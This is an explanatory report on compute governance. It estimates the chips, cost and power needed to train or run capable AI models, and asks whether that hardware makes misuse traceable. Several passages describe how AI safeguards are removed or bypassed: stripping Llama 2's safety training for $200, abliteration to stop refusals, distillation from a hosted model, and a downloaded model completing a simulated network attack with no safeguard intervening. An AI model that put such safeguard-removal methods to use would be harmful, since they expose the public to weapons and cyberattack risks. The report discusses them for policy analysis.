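# Does dangerous AI misuse need expensive specialised hardware, and can that hardware be traced?

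## The argument and the terms it uses

Compute governance is the attempt to shape how people build and use artificial intelligence by controlling or monitoring the hardware it runs on. Compute means computing power, and also the machines that supply it. Companies build the most capable AI models in large data centres, using thousands of specialised chips, and governments have started to see those chips as worth counting and restricting. In October 2022, for instance, the United States barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. The case for such measures rests partly on rivalry between states and partly on the risk of misuse. Supporters hope that the need for scarce, bulky hardware will hold back people who want to do serious harm with AI, or at least make them easier to detect.

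Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents, incompetence, and cases where an AI agent breaks into a computer nobody told it to attack. They describe a "Misuse Chain", in which someone acquires the capability to do harm, does it, and then society responds. Hardware matters at the first stage, where they say there may be room to intervene if a model is too large for people to train or run easily on readily available computers.

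Spelled out, the argument that hardware can stop or expose misuse has four premises.

1. The worst misuse needs capabilities near the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date.
2. Those capabilities need large amounts of specialised hardware.
3. Few firms make that hardware and few own it.
4. Getting and using it therefore leaves records that someone can act on in time.

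All four have to hold for the same act of misuse. If an attack needs only a small model that runs on a laptop, it doesn't matter how few companies make data-centre chips. Most of the reasoning about hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from universities, think tanks and OpenAI. The paper is about governing AI in general, and mostly about building models. Applying its reasoning to a terrorist or a criminal gang takes some extra steps, including the link between harm and frontier models.

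AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major terrorist attack by cyber, biological or chemical means, with help from AI, as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. It is less clear whether such an attack would need a frontier model, and the nearest evidence comes from less severe cases. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the armed group in Nigeria. By their account, the group has used major frontier systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and improve its own security. None of this reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack, and the capabilities of 2023's frontier systems are no longer hard to match. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts China's best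 models about six and a half months behind the American ones across dozens of tests, and most of the companies that build them let anyone download their best work. So the claim that a particular kind of misuse needs a frontier model holds only until a good enough model is free to download.

### Training, inference, chips and weights

An AI model of this kind is a file containing billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the computation that sets those numbers before anyone uses the model. An email program goes through training on a small scale when it learns to spot junk from millions of messages that people have marked as junk. Inference is running the finished model, which a computer does each time a chatbot replies to a question. One training run takes far more computing than one reply, but the replies add up, and Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate from Amazon's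 cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as 2.5 times 1.2. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the usual estimate is about 2 × 10²⁵.

An AI chip is a processor built to do such sums in parallel. The standard example is Nvidia's H100, which at its peak does 990 trillion of them a second. A person doing one sum a second would need about 31 million years to match one second of its work. Because chips differ in speed, researchers often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. The graphics card in a gaming PC is similar to an AI chip and can run small models. However, Sastry and colleagues use the term "AI chip" only for high-end data-centre hardware, and the American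 export rules of 2022 made exceptions for consumer cards.

What people can do with a model depends heavily on who holds its parameters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download. Anyone who has downloaded them can copy, edit and run the model with nobody watching. With a hosted model, the company keeps the parameters on its own servers, can record what each customer does, and can close accounts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an open-weight model, and Anthropic's Claude is a hosted one. A company can turn a hosted model into an open-weight one at any time, but it cannot recall the copies afterwards.

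### Why hardware, and not data or algorithms

AI developers need skilled people and three technical ingredients: data for the model to learn from, algorithms that determine how it learns, and compute to carry out the learning. Sastry and colleagues compare these four as places where a government might intervene. They rate compute "high" on four properties, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They give no "high" ratings to data, algorithms or talent. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the reasons for them are mostly physical and easy to check.

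Clusters for frontier training are detectable because they are so large. When they wrote, such a cluster held tens of thousands of chips. Their example is an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s. Each unit of eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling or networking. A site like that requires permits, a grid connection and a very large building. Datasets and algorithms are harder to detect, because a dataset fits on hard drives and a person can remember an algorithm.

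Excludability means that the holder can keep others out. Only one party can use a chip's computing power at a given moment, and whoever has the chip can cut others off, if only by unplugging it. A hacker who steals time on it loses access once the owner notices. Information is not excludable in this way, because a published paper or dataset costs almost nothing to copy and the copies survive if the original is deleted. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

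Officials can also count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, how much memory it has and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. They can then use these numbers in rules. Data and algorithms are rated "medium" on this measure. A dataset's size can be measured in gigabytes, but it is a poor guide to what a developer can do with the data.

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. A regulator who wants to know where such chips go can therefore start by contacting a few companies. This approach would not work for text and images, which developers often collect from the public internet.

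In the same comparison, Sastry and colleagues also rate the finished model that training produces "low" for detectability, "low" for quantifiability and only "medium" for excludability. These ratings matter more for misuse than the others, because someone who wants to misuse AI needs a finished model, and needs the giant cluster only if there is no other way to get a model.

Popular versions of the argument tend to leave out this distinction. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for general readers by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, says that training advanced systems takes tens of thousands of chips "which cannot be acquired or used inconspicuously". Given the scale of chip smuggling, that claim is stronger than the evidence allows, even for training. The summary also mentions that several of the full paper's authors work at OpenAI, and calls suspicion about this healthy.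 The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* repeats the four properties and adds that frontier AI needs compute, but it also says that restrictions on compute can be avoided by smuggling chips or renting data-centre capacity in another country.

### Limits that Sastry and colleagues concede

The full paper is much more cautious and keeps returning to the problem of efficiency. Each year, better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given level of performance, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. A fixed capability therefore gets cheaper and easier to hide. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most advanced models improve too. As long as larger training runs keep producing better models, the best ones at any date will still come from a few organisations that a government can watch.

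That reply works if the concern is who has the best model. But misuse often depends on a model's absolute capability, since a model that can help design a pathogen stays just as dangerous after a better one comes out. The better model may help defenders, and the paper ultimately relies on this when it argues that society should use the hardware it can govern to prepare for harms from the hardware it cannot. Rob Wiblin's podcast interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after* reaches a similar conclusion. Its introduction suggests that training which once took a supercomputer may be possible on a home computer within "a decade or two", and Heim, a lead author of the paper, presents controls on compute as a way to gain years.

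Some dangerous models may never have needed much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has no harmful purpose, took fewer than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A specialised model for designing toxins or pathogens might need similarly little. Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance could be ineffective against such models, or could restrict a lot of harmless research as well.

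People can also change a model after training. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers used one graphics processor and $200 to strip the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The modified model then complied with the vast majority of requests for harmful information. Meta's investment in safety testing before release did not prevent this.

An owner can hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although the authors knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way. Finding the building also does not reveal what runs inside it. The operator would have to keep records of that and share them, which raises problems of privacy and trade secrecy. Buyers shut out of the market may smuggle chips, rent them abroad, or combine larger numbers of weaker ones.

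Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer-scale hardware from compute governance, to protect privacy and avoid giving governments too much power. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so the exemption would cover nearly all chips. It would also cover any misuse that can be carried out on a home computer.

### Five routes to misuse

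A malicious person or group can obtain a capable model in five ways, and the hardware they need depends greatly on which they use.

| Route | Hardware the actor needs | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | Tens of thousands of AI chips and tens of megawatts of power | Chip makers and sellers, cloud companies, power suppliers, analysts of satellite images |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Usually under 1% of the compute of the original training; one chip for a small model | A cloud company, if the actor rents the chips; otherwise perhaps nobody |
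| Run an open-weight model unchanged | From an ordinary computer for a small model to a few dozen AI chips for a very large one | As for adapting |
| Use a hosted model | A phone or a laptop | The company that hosts the model |
| Steal a closed model | Little for the theft; then as much as for running a very large model | The developer during the break-in; later a cloud company, if the actor rents the chips |

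The four premises fit training better than they fit the other routes. In the interview with Wiblin, Heim guessed that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably fewer than 30, were then ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months. A watch list of that length is practical. But a terrorist group seems to have little reason to order that many chips when the other routes cost so much less.

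The figure of 1% for adapting a model comes from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Frontier training runs have grown so large that 1% of one can still be out of reach for an amateur. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the biggest open-weight models to lie mainly with well-resourced actors, because serving and modifying these models takes substantial compute and expertise. Their framework calls for some caution, since the safety organisation Concordia AI produced it jointly with Z.AI, a company that releases such models. They also note that the barrier can fall, because once one capable group has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, everyone else can run that version without repeating the work.

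Tracing is hardest when someone is running a model. Developers of open-weight models cannot see who uses their work or trace an act of misuse back to a person. Sastry and colleagues call it "extremely difficult" to detect which computers are running individual copies, and they give this as a reason to regulate the building of models as well as their use. Tracing is a little easier when the chips are rented. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer used and for how many hours, because it bills by them, but according to Heim it usually knows little else. It can also cut the customer off, which the seller of a chip cannot do once the chip has left the country.

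Someone who uses a hosted model needs no special hardware, but this route may leave the best records, because every request passes through the provider's servers. Anthropic recently found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hardware still matters indirectly, because its scarcity is one reason people use a provider instead of running a comparable model themselves. A provider can also log requests without knowing who the customer is. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that the company could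 not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide. Know-your-customer checks, which require a seller to establish who a customer is before serving them, are meant to close that gap. Even a good record doesn't guarantee a timely response. The Boko Haram interviews describe years of use, and it is unclear from them whether any provider noticed.

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training, and the developer has no more control over the stolen copy than over a published one. The thief still needs the hardware to run a very large model, and that requirement could grow. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* considers what would happen if developers came to rely on using much more compute for each answer. Open and stolen weights would then matter somewhat less, because they would be of limited use without the chips to run the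 model at full strength. Rules that rely on training compute might also become less effective, because the amount used in training would no longer be a good guide to what a model can do.

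## The hardware needed to train a frontier model

Of the five routes to misuse, training a frontier model leaves the largest trace, and two formulas are enough to work out how large. The first estimates the amount of computation in a training run:

> training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token the model reads, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with size, derives the factor of 6 this way.

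Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula should use the number of active parameters, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) does. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model now in training that has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active, and will be trained on 18 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this run. Counting all 535 billion parameters would give a figure 23 times too high.

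The second formula turns computation into chips:

> chips = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds)

Chips do not sustain their peak speed because they spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the speed achieved in frontier training at 40% to 70% of that peak.

### From 145,000 chips to 290

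Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing for AI, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), 25 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and *Power & grid demand* reproduces the Epoch AI table that contains the estimate. An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. At 40% of peak, one chip does roughly 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time would take about 145,000 chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives the H100's release price as $34,000, so the chips alone would cost about $4.9 billion. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other overheads, they would draw about 200 megawatts, enough to make the site hard to hide.

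Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* provides a check on these round numbers. It estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to about 102,000 chips for 100 days. The estimates would match if xAI achieved 57% of the chips' peak performance instead of 40%. Epoch warns that its figure rests largely on vague public statements by xAI, so there is little point in choosing between the two. It puts the cost of the run at about $490 million, based on rental rates of around $2 per chip per hour. That is a tenth of what the chips in the example would cost to buy. A buyer can go on using the chips for other work, but a customer who rents them needs far less money, though few sellers could supply 100,000 chips to one customer without noticing.

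The same sums for smaller runs, again at 40% of peak for 100 days, look like this:

| Training compute (FLOP) | For comparison | H100s | Price of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 | 145,000 | $4.9 billion | 200 MW |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | GPT-5 | 18,000 | $620 million | 26 MW |
| 10²⁵ | Half of GPT-4 | 2,900 | $98 million | 4 MW |
| 10²⁴ | Two-fifths of the Marin run | 290 | $10 million | 0.4 MW |

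GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and was also a frontier model. If Epoch's estimates are right, OpenAI trained it with about an eighth of the compute used for Grok 4. So frontier models released around the same time can be trained with very different amounts of hardware, and the largest training run is a poor guide to the minimum a developer needs.

Somewhere within the last three rows, the hardware becomes hard to spot. A run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP still takes a substantial data centre. A run of 10²⁵ fits in part of an ordinary one, and a developer could use 800 chips for a year instead of 2,900 for 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ needs only 36 servers of eight chips each, and fewer with newer hardware. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting existing models for national use, takes 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second as the speed of Nvidia's B200, and at that speed 16 servers would be enough. By Epoch's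 count, the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, so an investigator looking for 290 of them would be looking for about one chip in 70,000.

The formulas cover only the final training run. Epoch AI finds that companies use many times as much compute as on that run for experiments, dead ends and models they never release. A newcomer who had to discover everything alone would need much more compute than the table shows, but newcomers can copy published work. Marin, for good scientific reasons, publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes, and anyone with a few hundred chips can learn from them.

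### Why gaming cards and ordinary processors do badly

A chip's usefulness for training depends only partly on how many operations it can perform per second, so someone couldn't avoid the market for AI chips just by buying enough gaming PCs.

An ordinary processor is too slow to train a frontier model. It handles a few varied tasks in quick succession, and even a good desktop processor manages only a few trillion operations a second, hundreds of times fewer than an H100. Gaming cards come much closer to an H100's speed, but their first weakness is memory. A chip can only multiply numbers that have reached it, so slow memory leaves its arithmetic units idle. AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch describes as their most expensive component. Gaming cards have slower memory and less of it. Training also needs memory for more than the parameters, because the computer keeps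 running records of how each one has been changing. A common rule of thumb is a total of 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 72 billion parameters then needs over a terabyte, more than 36 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each could hold.

Developers have to split a model that is too large for one chip. Different chips can share a single large multiplication, or each can hold a few of the model's layers and pass results to the next. Developers also run many copies side by side on different text and combine what they learn. All of these methods require chips to exchange data. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* describes chips in a normal run updating each other several times per second. Data centres use special cables and switches for this. Internet connections are about 100 to 1,000 times slower, according to Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms*, though Pluralis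 sells training over the internet and argues that the difference is manageable. Data movement may eventually limit training in even the best data centres. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* projects that it will hold back runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Hardware failures also interrupt large training runs. In a tightly connected run, one failed chip can stop all the others until an engineer or a program replaces it and restarts the run from a saved copy. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a run on 145,000 chips would lose one every 18 minutes. A run on 290 chips would lose one every six days, so it barely has this problem. A warehouse of gaming cards would be interrupted more often than a data centre doing the same work, because it needs more cards and more cables between them.

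The largest training runs have the greatest need for specialised hardware. An actor who wants to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP still does best with specialised AI chips, but needs so few that they are difficult to trace. Whether such a run is dangerous depends on what a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can do, which changes every year.

### Better algorithms

Training a model to a fixed level of capability takes less compute each year, and estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold. Reaching Grok 4's level with 10²⁴ FLOP would require a 500-fold reduction, which would take nearly six years at 3-fold a year, two years at 20-fold, and a year and a half at 60-fold.

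Much of the disagreement comes from what people measure. One of Epoch's estimates is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. It covers only models up to 2023 and only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The high figures come from a cruder method, which tracks the least compute anyone had used by each date to reach a given score on a broad set of tests. For models released between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages across different scores.

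The second method captures everything that helps a latecomer, including cleaner data, training on the outputs of stronger models, and extra training that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. Some of this shifts compute from training to use, since a model that reasons at length needs more compute each time somebody uses it. The method also overstates progress in places. Newer developers may have tuned their models to the tests, and because the method selects the model trained with the least compute at each date, one mistaken compute estimate can distort the whole trend. At individual scores, the estimated reduction in training compute ranges from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. A sensible forecast for the coming year is therefore very wide, perhaps a 20-fold reduction, with anything from 2-fold to 200-fold plausible.

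*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that even 3 times a year is too high for algorithms in the strict sense. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has a bigger advantage over its predecessors in larger models. Developers adopted it once, but its benefit grew with their models, so in Epoch's method that one change looks like continuing progress. Apart from the transformer and a correction to the balance between model size and data, the essay puts all the gains since 2018 at less than tenfold. Its author also suspects that the estimate of 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts some hardware improvements twice. The author admits to having no experience of training language models. The essay gives the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI spent about $43,000 training in 2019 and which a project called nanochat now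 matches for $73. That 600-fold saving comes roughly from a factor of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for better use of the chips, and 8 for better data.

Which of those factors counts as an "algorithm" matters a great deal for explaining scientific progress but hardly at all for assessing misuse, because a malicious developer can use better data as easily as a better design. The broad measures are therefore the relevant ones here, even though they are noisy.

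Models with similar capabilities can take very different amounts of compute to train. Grok 4 scored above 65 on a well-known index of AI capabilities in July 2025. Less than three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 and took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, under 1% of Grok 4's total. Algorithms did not improve 130-fold in that time, so xAI much more likely used far more compute than the score required. This still weakens the hardware argument, because by the formula above DeepSeek's run needed about 1,100 H100s for 100 days, rather than 145,000. However, DeepSeek had money, skilled staff and earlier models to build on, which a terrorist group would not.

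### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains the weaker model to produce similar answers. This can work through an ordinary customer account, without access to the stronger model's parameters. The weaker model learns in a short training run what the stronger one learned in a long one. The compute formula then gives a misleadingly low number, because it leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model.

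In the most prominent recent allegation, Michael Kratsios, science adviser to the US president, accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, of using outputs from Anthropic's model Fable as training data. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the charge, without a response from Moonshot, alongside tests that may bear on it. The British and American government institutes for AI testing gave several models 41 known weaknesses in Google's Chrome browser and measured how far each got towards exploiting them. The leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, although its general scores are close to theirs.

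The Decoder's explanation is that Anthropic blocks requests for advanced hacking, so a company copying Claude's answers would collect very few on that subject. Its model would be good at subjects where Claude's answers aren't restricted and weaker at others. This fits the results but is far from proof, because a model whose developer copied nothing and put less effort into hacking skills would show the same pattern. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards for the test.

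Kratsios also claimed that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export rules restrict. If both claims are true, Kimi K3 is a weak example of distillation substituting for hardware, because Moonshot also had the hardware.

Still, distillation in general clearly lowers the compute a follower needs, and it affects misuse mainly through what followers publish. A criminal has no reason to distil a frontier model if a company does it first and releases the result. The Kimi K3 tests are somewhat reassuring if the explanation is correct, because refusals on a hosted model would then protect against its imitators too. Anyone copying a model on a large scale also has to send a great many requests to its provider. This replaces a trace in hardware with one in the provider's records, which could be easier to find.

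This is only limited reassurance, though, because in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not intervene.

### Training spread over many sites

A developer might split its hardware across several sites if one big cluster is easy to detect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In one, a large company links several of its own data centres. In the other, volunteers or strangers pool their chips over the internet.

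Splitting a training run across several company-owned sites would make it only slightly harder to detect. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem* finds it feasible to spread a 10-gigawatt training run over about a dozen sites, but each site would still draw hundreds of megawatts and belong to a well-known company. Training on chips pooled over the internet would be harder to detect. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025) points out that many proposals for regulating AI depend on this kind of training staying far behind the frontier.

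Home connections upload at about 60 megabits a second. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, so sharing one full update over such a connection would take about eight days. Training V3 involved some 235,000 updates, so sharing every one in full would take about 5,000 years.

Engineers get around this by sending less data. With a method called DiLoCo, each participant trains a separate copy of the model for many steps, then shares only the overall change. Going from one participant to eight reduces performance about as much as losing a third of the compute. If that pattern held up to 10,000 participants, training would take about six times as much compute as with one participant to get the same result. Compression reduces the data further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run whose participants trained for 30 steps between exchanges, then sent only the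 64 largest values out of every 4,096. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 to record its position, compared with 32 for an uncompressed value. This made the messages 146 times smaller. Participants kept whatever they had not sent and added it to later updates.

Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind by compute when Lidin and colleagues published it in March 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4, released eight months earlier, took about 1,000 times as much. Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on a standard test of general knowledge, against 65.6 for the largest Llama 2 model, which Meta released in 2023. Anyone can download a far better model today, so someone intent on misuse would have no reason to train one this way.

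Other projects claim larger models, but they usually count parameters and ignore the amount of training. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a model with 100 billion parameters that was trained on only 1.1 billion tokens over two days before the team stopped to save money. That took about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B. 0G Labs (2026) claims the record for a 107-billion-parameter model from July 2025, but its press release gives no token count. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a much larger training run on the network that Covenant used. To reach Grok 4's compute, a model with a trillion active parameters would have to be trained on more than 80 trillion tokens.

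Covenant-72B also needed specialised hardware. Each participant had to supply at least eight B200 chips, and there were about 20 participants, according to Clark in *ImportAI 449*. Cruz, who works on a rival system, estimates that this cost each participant around $50 an hour and says almost nobody can join on those terms. Someone who controlled all of the roughly 160 chips could train the model more easily in one room.

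*Agora* (2026) describes a training run closer to the picture of strangers with gaming PCs. Some 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards, spent 40 days training a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. They reached 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. The run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, or 1/19,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Each machine holds only part of the model and no participant ever has all of it, so a malicious contributor can't take the trained model. A malicious organiser would have to recruit hundreds of helpers or own the machines.

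The gap between decentralised and frontier training could narrow. Epoch finds that the largest decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against 5-fold for frontier training, and calculates that they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch doesn't expect this. It thinks the techniques could probably work at frontier scale, but that the organisers would struggle to find enough chips. Folding@home, which simulated proteins for medical research, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. At its peak it could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, enough to train GPT-4 but not Grok 4. A network as expensive as Bitcoin's could supply far more than Grok 4 needed, but Bitcoin pays people to take part.

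A decentralised run is also hard to keep secret, because recruiting strangers is a public activity. Covenant's participants coordinated through a public blockchain and uploaded their updates to storage whose location everyone on the network could see. As Epoch notes, decentralised training may weaken a law that relies on inspecting large data centres, but it looks much less useful to a small group trying to train a model in secret.

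### Laws that count training FLOP

Several governments have written training compute thresholds into law, or tried to. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains their appeal. Officials would prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. Developers can calculate training compute in advance. A high threshold also spares small companies and universities, which cannot afford to reach it.

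The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* describes a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP that helps determine which models count as general-purpose.

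The European Commission's guidelines (2025) give two ways to calculate training compute, one from the model's architecture and one from the hardware. These are essentially the two formulas above. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives an example of each. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Training another for 370,000 H100-hours takes 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies that the chips ran at about half their peak speed.

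If a capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP this year and a third of that next year, a developer can build it next year without reaching a compute threshold fixed at this year's level. This may already have happened. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp falls below the European threshold, while Grok 4, with a similar score, is 50 times above it. Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability.

Belfield says compute thresholds should rise over time so that they catch only a few frontier systems, which keeps the burden on industry low. Rising thresholds are unsuited to preventing misuse, because the danger depends on a model's absolute capability. Belfield also concedes that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced.

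The stronger reply is that the compute threshold is only a presumption. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* notes that the Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its number of parameters, the size of its dataset, or the kinds of input and output it handles. Compute then works as a simple first filter, and officials can add models that fall below the threshold if they know those models exist. They would know about an open-weight release that a company announces, but not about a model that a criminal trains in private and doesn't report.

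Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that people who modify a model take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If they can't find out the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. *Thomson* shows that the changes that matter most for misuse fall far below this. Its two models took 1.6 × 10²³ and 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP of further training. The same project tried abliteration, which edits a model's parameters so that it stops refusing requests. One trial on a small model took eight chips 15 minutes and used about 4.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about one 700,000th of the threshold.

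## The hardware needed to run a model

Using a finished model takes far less computation than training it. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six for each token of training, and users process far fewer tokens than developers do. The Marin model described above will train on 18 trillion tokens. Writing a million tokens with it, enough for several long books, would take about 4.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or one 54-millionth of the computation used in training. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do that in two minutes.

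A single H100 couldn't run the model, though, because its 80 gigabytes of memory would hold only part of the parameters. The amount of memory a model needs determines the minimum hardware for inference, and the speed of that memory limits how fast the model can generate text.

### Memory and speed

The memory a model needs is roughly:

> memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + working space

Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes (16 bits) during training. To run the model, they can round each parameter to four bits, or half a byte, usually with a small loss of quality. Epoch AI uses 0.54 bytes as the typical figure because a 4-bit file also contains extra numbers needed to undo the rounding. Training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter in total by the rule of thumb above, or about 30 times as much. The 72-billion-parameter model that was too large to train on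 36 gaming cards therefore takes up only 39 gigabytes at four bits, so two of those cards could run it.

Most of the working space goes to the KV cache, a record of the conversation so far. Without it, the computer would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, and each simultaneous conversation needs its own.

To produce one token, the chip has to read all the active parameters from memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, reads about 1.8 terabytes a second. A model with 40 billion parameters takes up 21.6 gigabytes at 0.54 bytes each, so the card can write at most 83 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads. The arithmetic for each token takes less than a tenth as long as reading the parameters, so the card's processors are idle most of the time.

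Companies that host models use this idle time to serve other customers. One pass through the parameters can produce a token for each of many conversations, so serving 50 people costs much less than 50 times the cost of serving one.

A single user can benefit from the idle time too, through speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks the whole draft in one pass. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a free program for running models, reports that this raised the speed of Kimi K3 for one user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on 16 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The large model accepted nearly five tokens per pass on coding tasks, but fewer than three on creative writing, where the next word is harder to guess.

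### Kimi K3 on rented chips

Kimi K3 is among the largest models that anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). The model consists largely of 896 blocks called experts, and each token passes through 16 of them. This design reduces arithmetic and memory reads but not storage, because the next token may need a different 16 experts, so the chips must have all 896 ready.

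At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of 18 H100s. The real file is larger. Runpod, a company that rents out AI chips, measured it at 1,561 gigabytes, an average of about 4.5 bits per parameter, because Moonshot stored only the experts at four bits and left the rest at 16. Twenty H100s could just hold that file, with almost nothing left for working space. Chips also usually come in servers of eight, so the practical options look like this:

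| Chips | Total memory | Can it run Kimi K3? | Rental price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 640 GB | No | – |
| 8 B200s | 1,536 GB | No, 25 GB too small | – |
| 8 B300s | 2,304 GB | Yes, with 16 conversations of up to 128,000 tokens each | $72 |
| 16 B200s | 3,072 GB | Yes | – |
| 32 H100s | 2,560 GB | Yes, with conversations of up to a million tokens | $64 |

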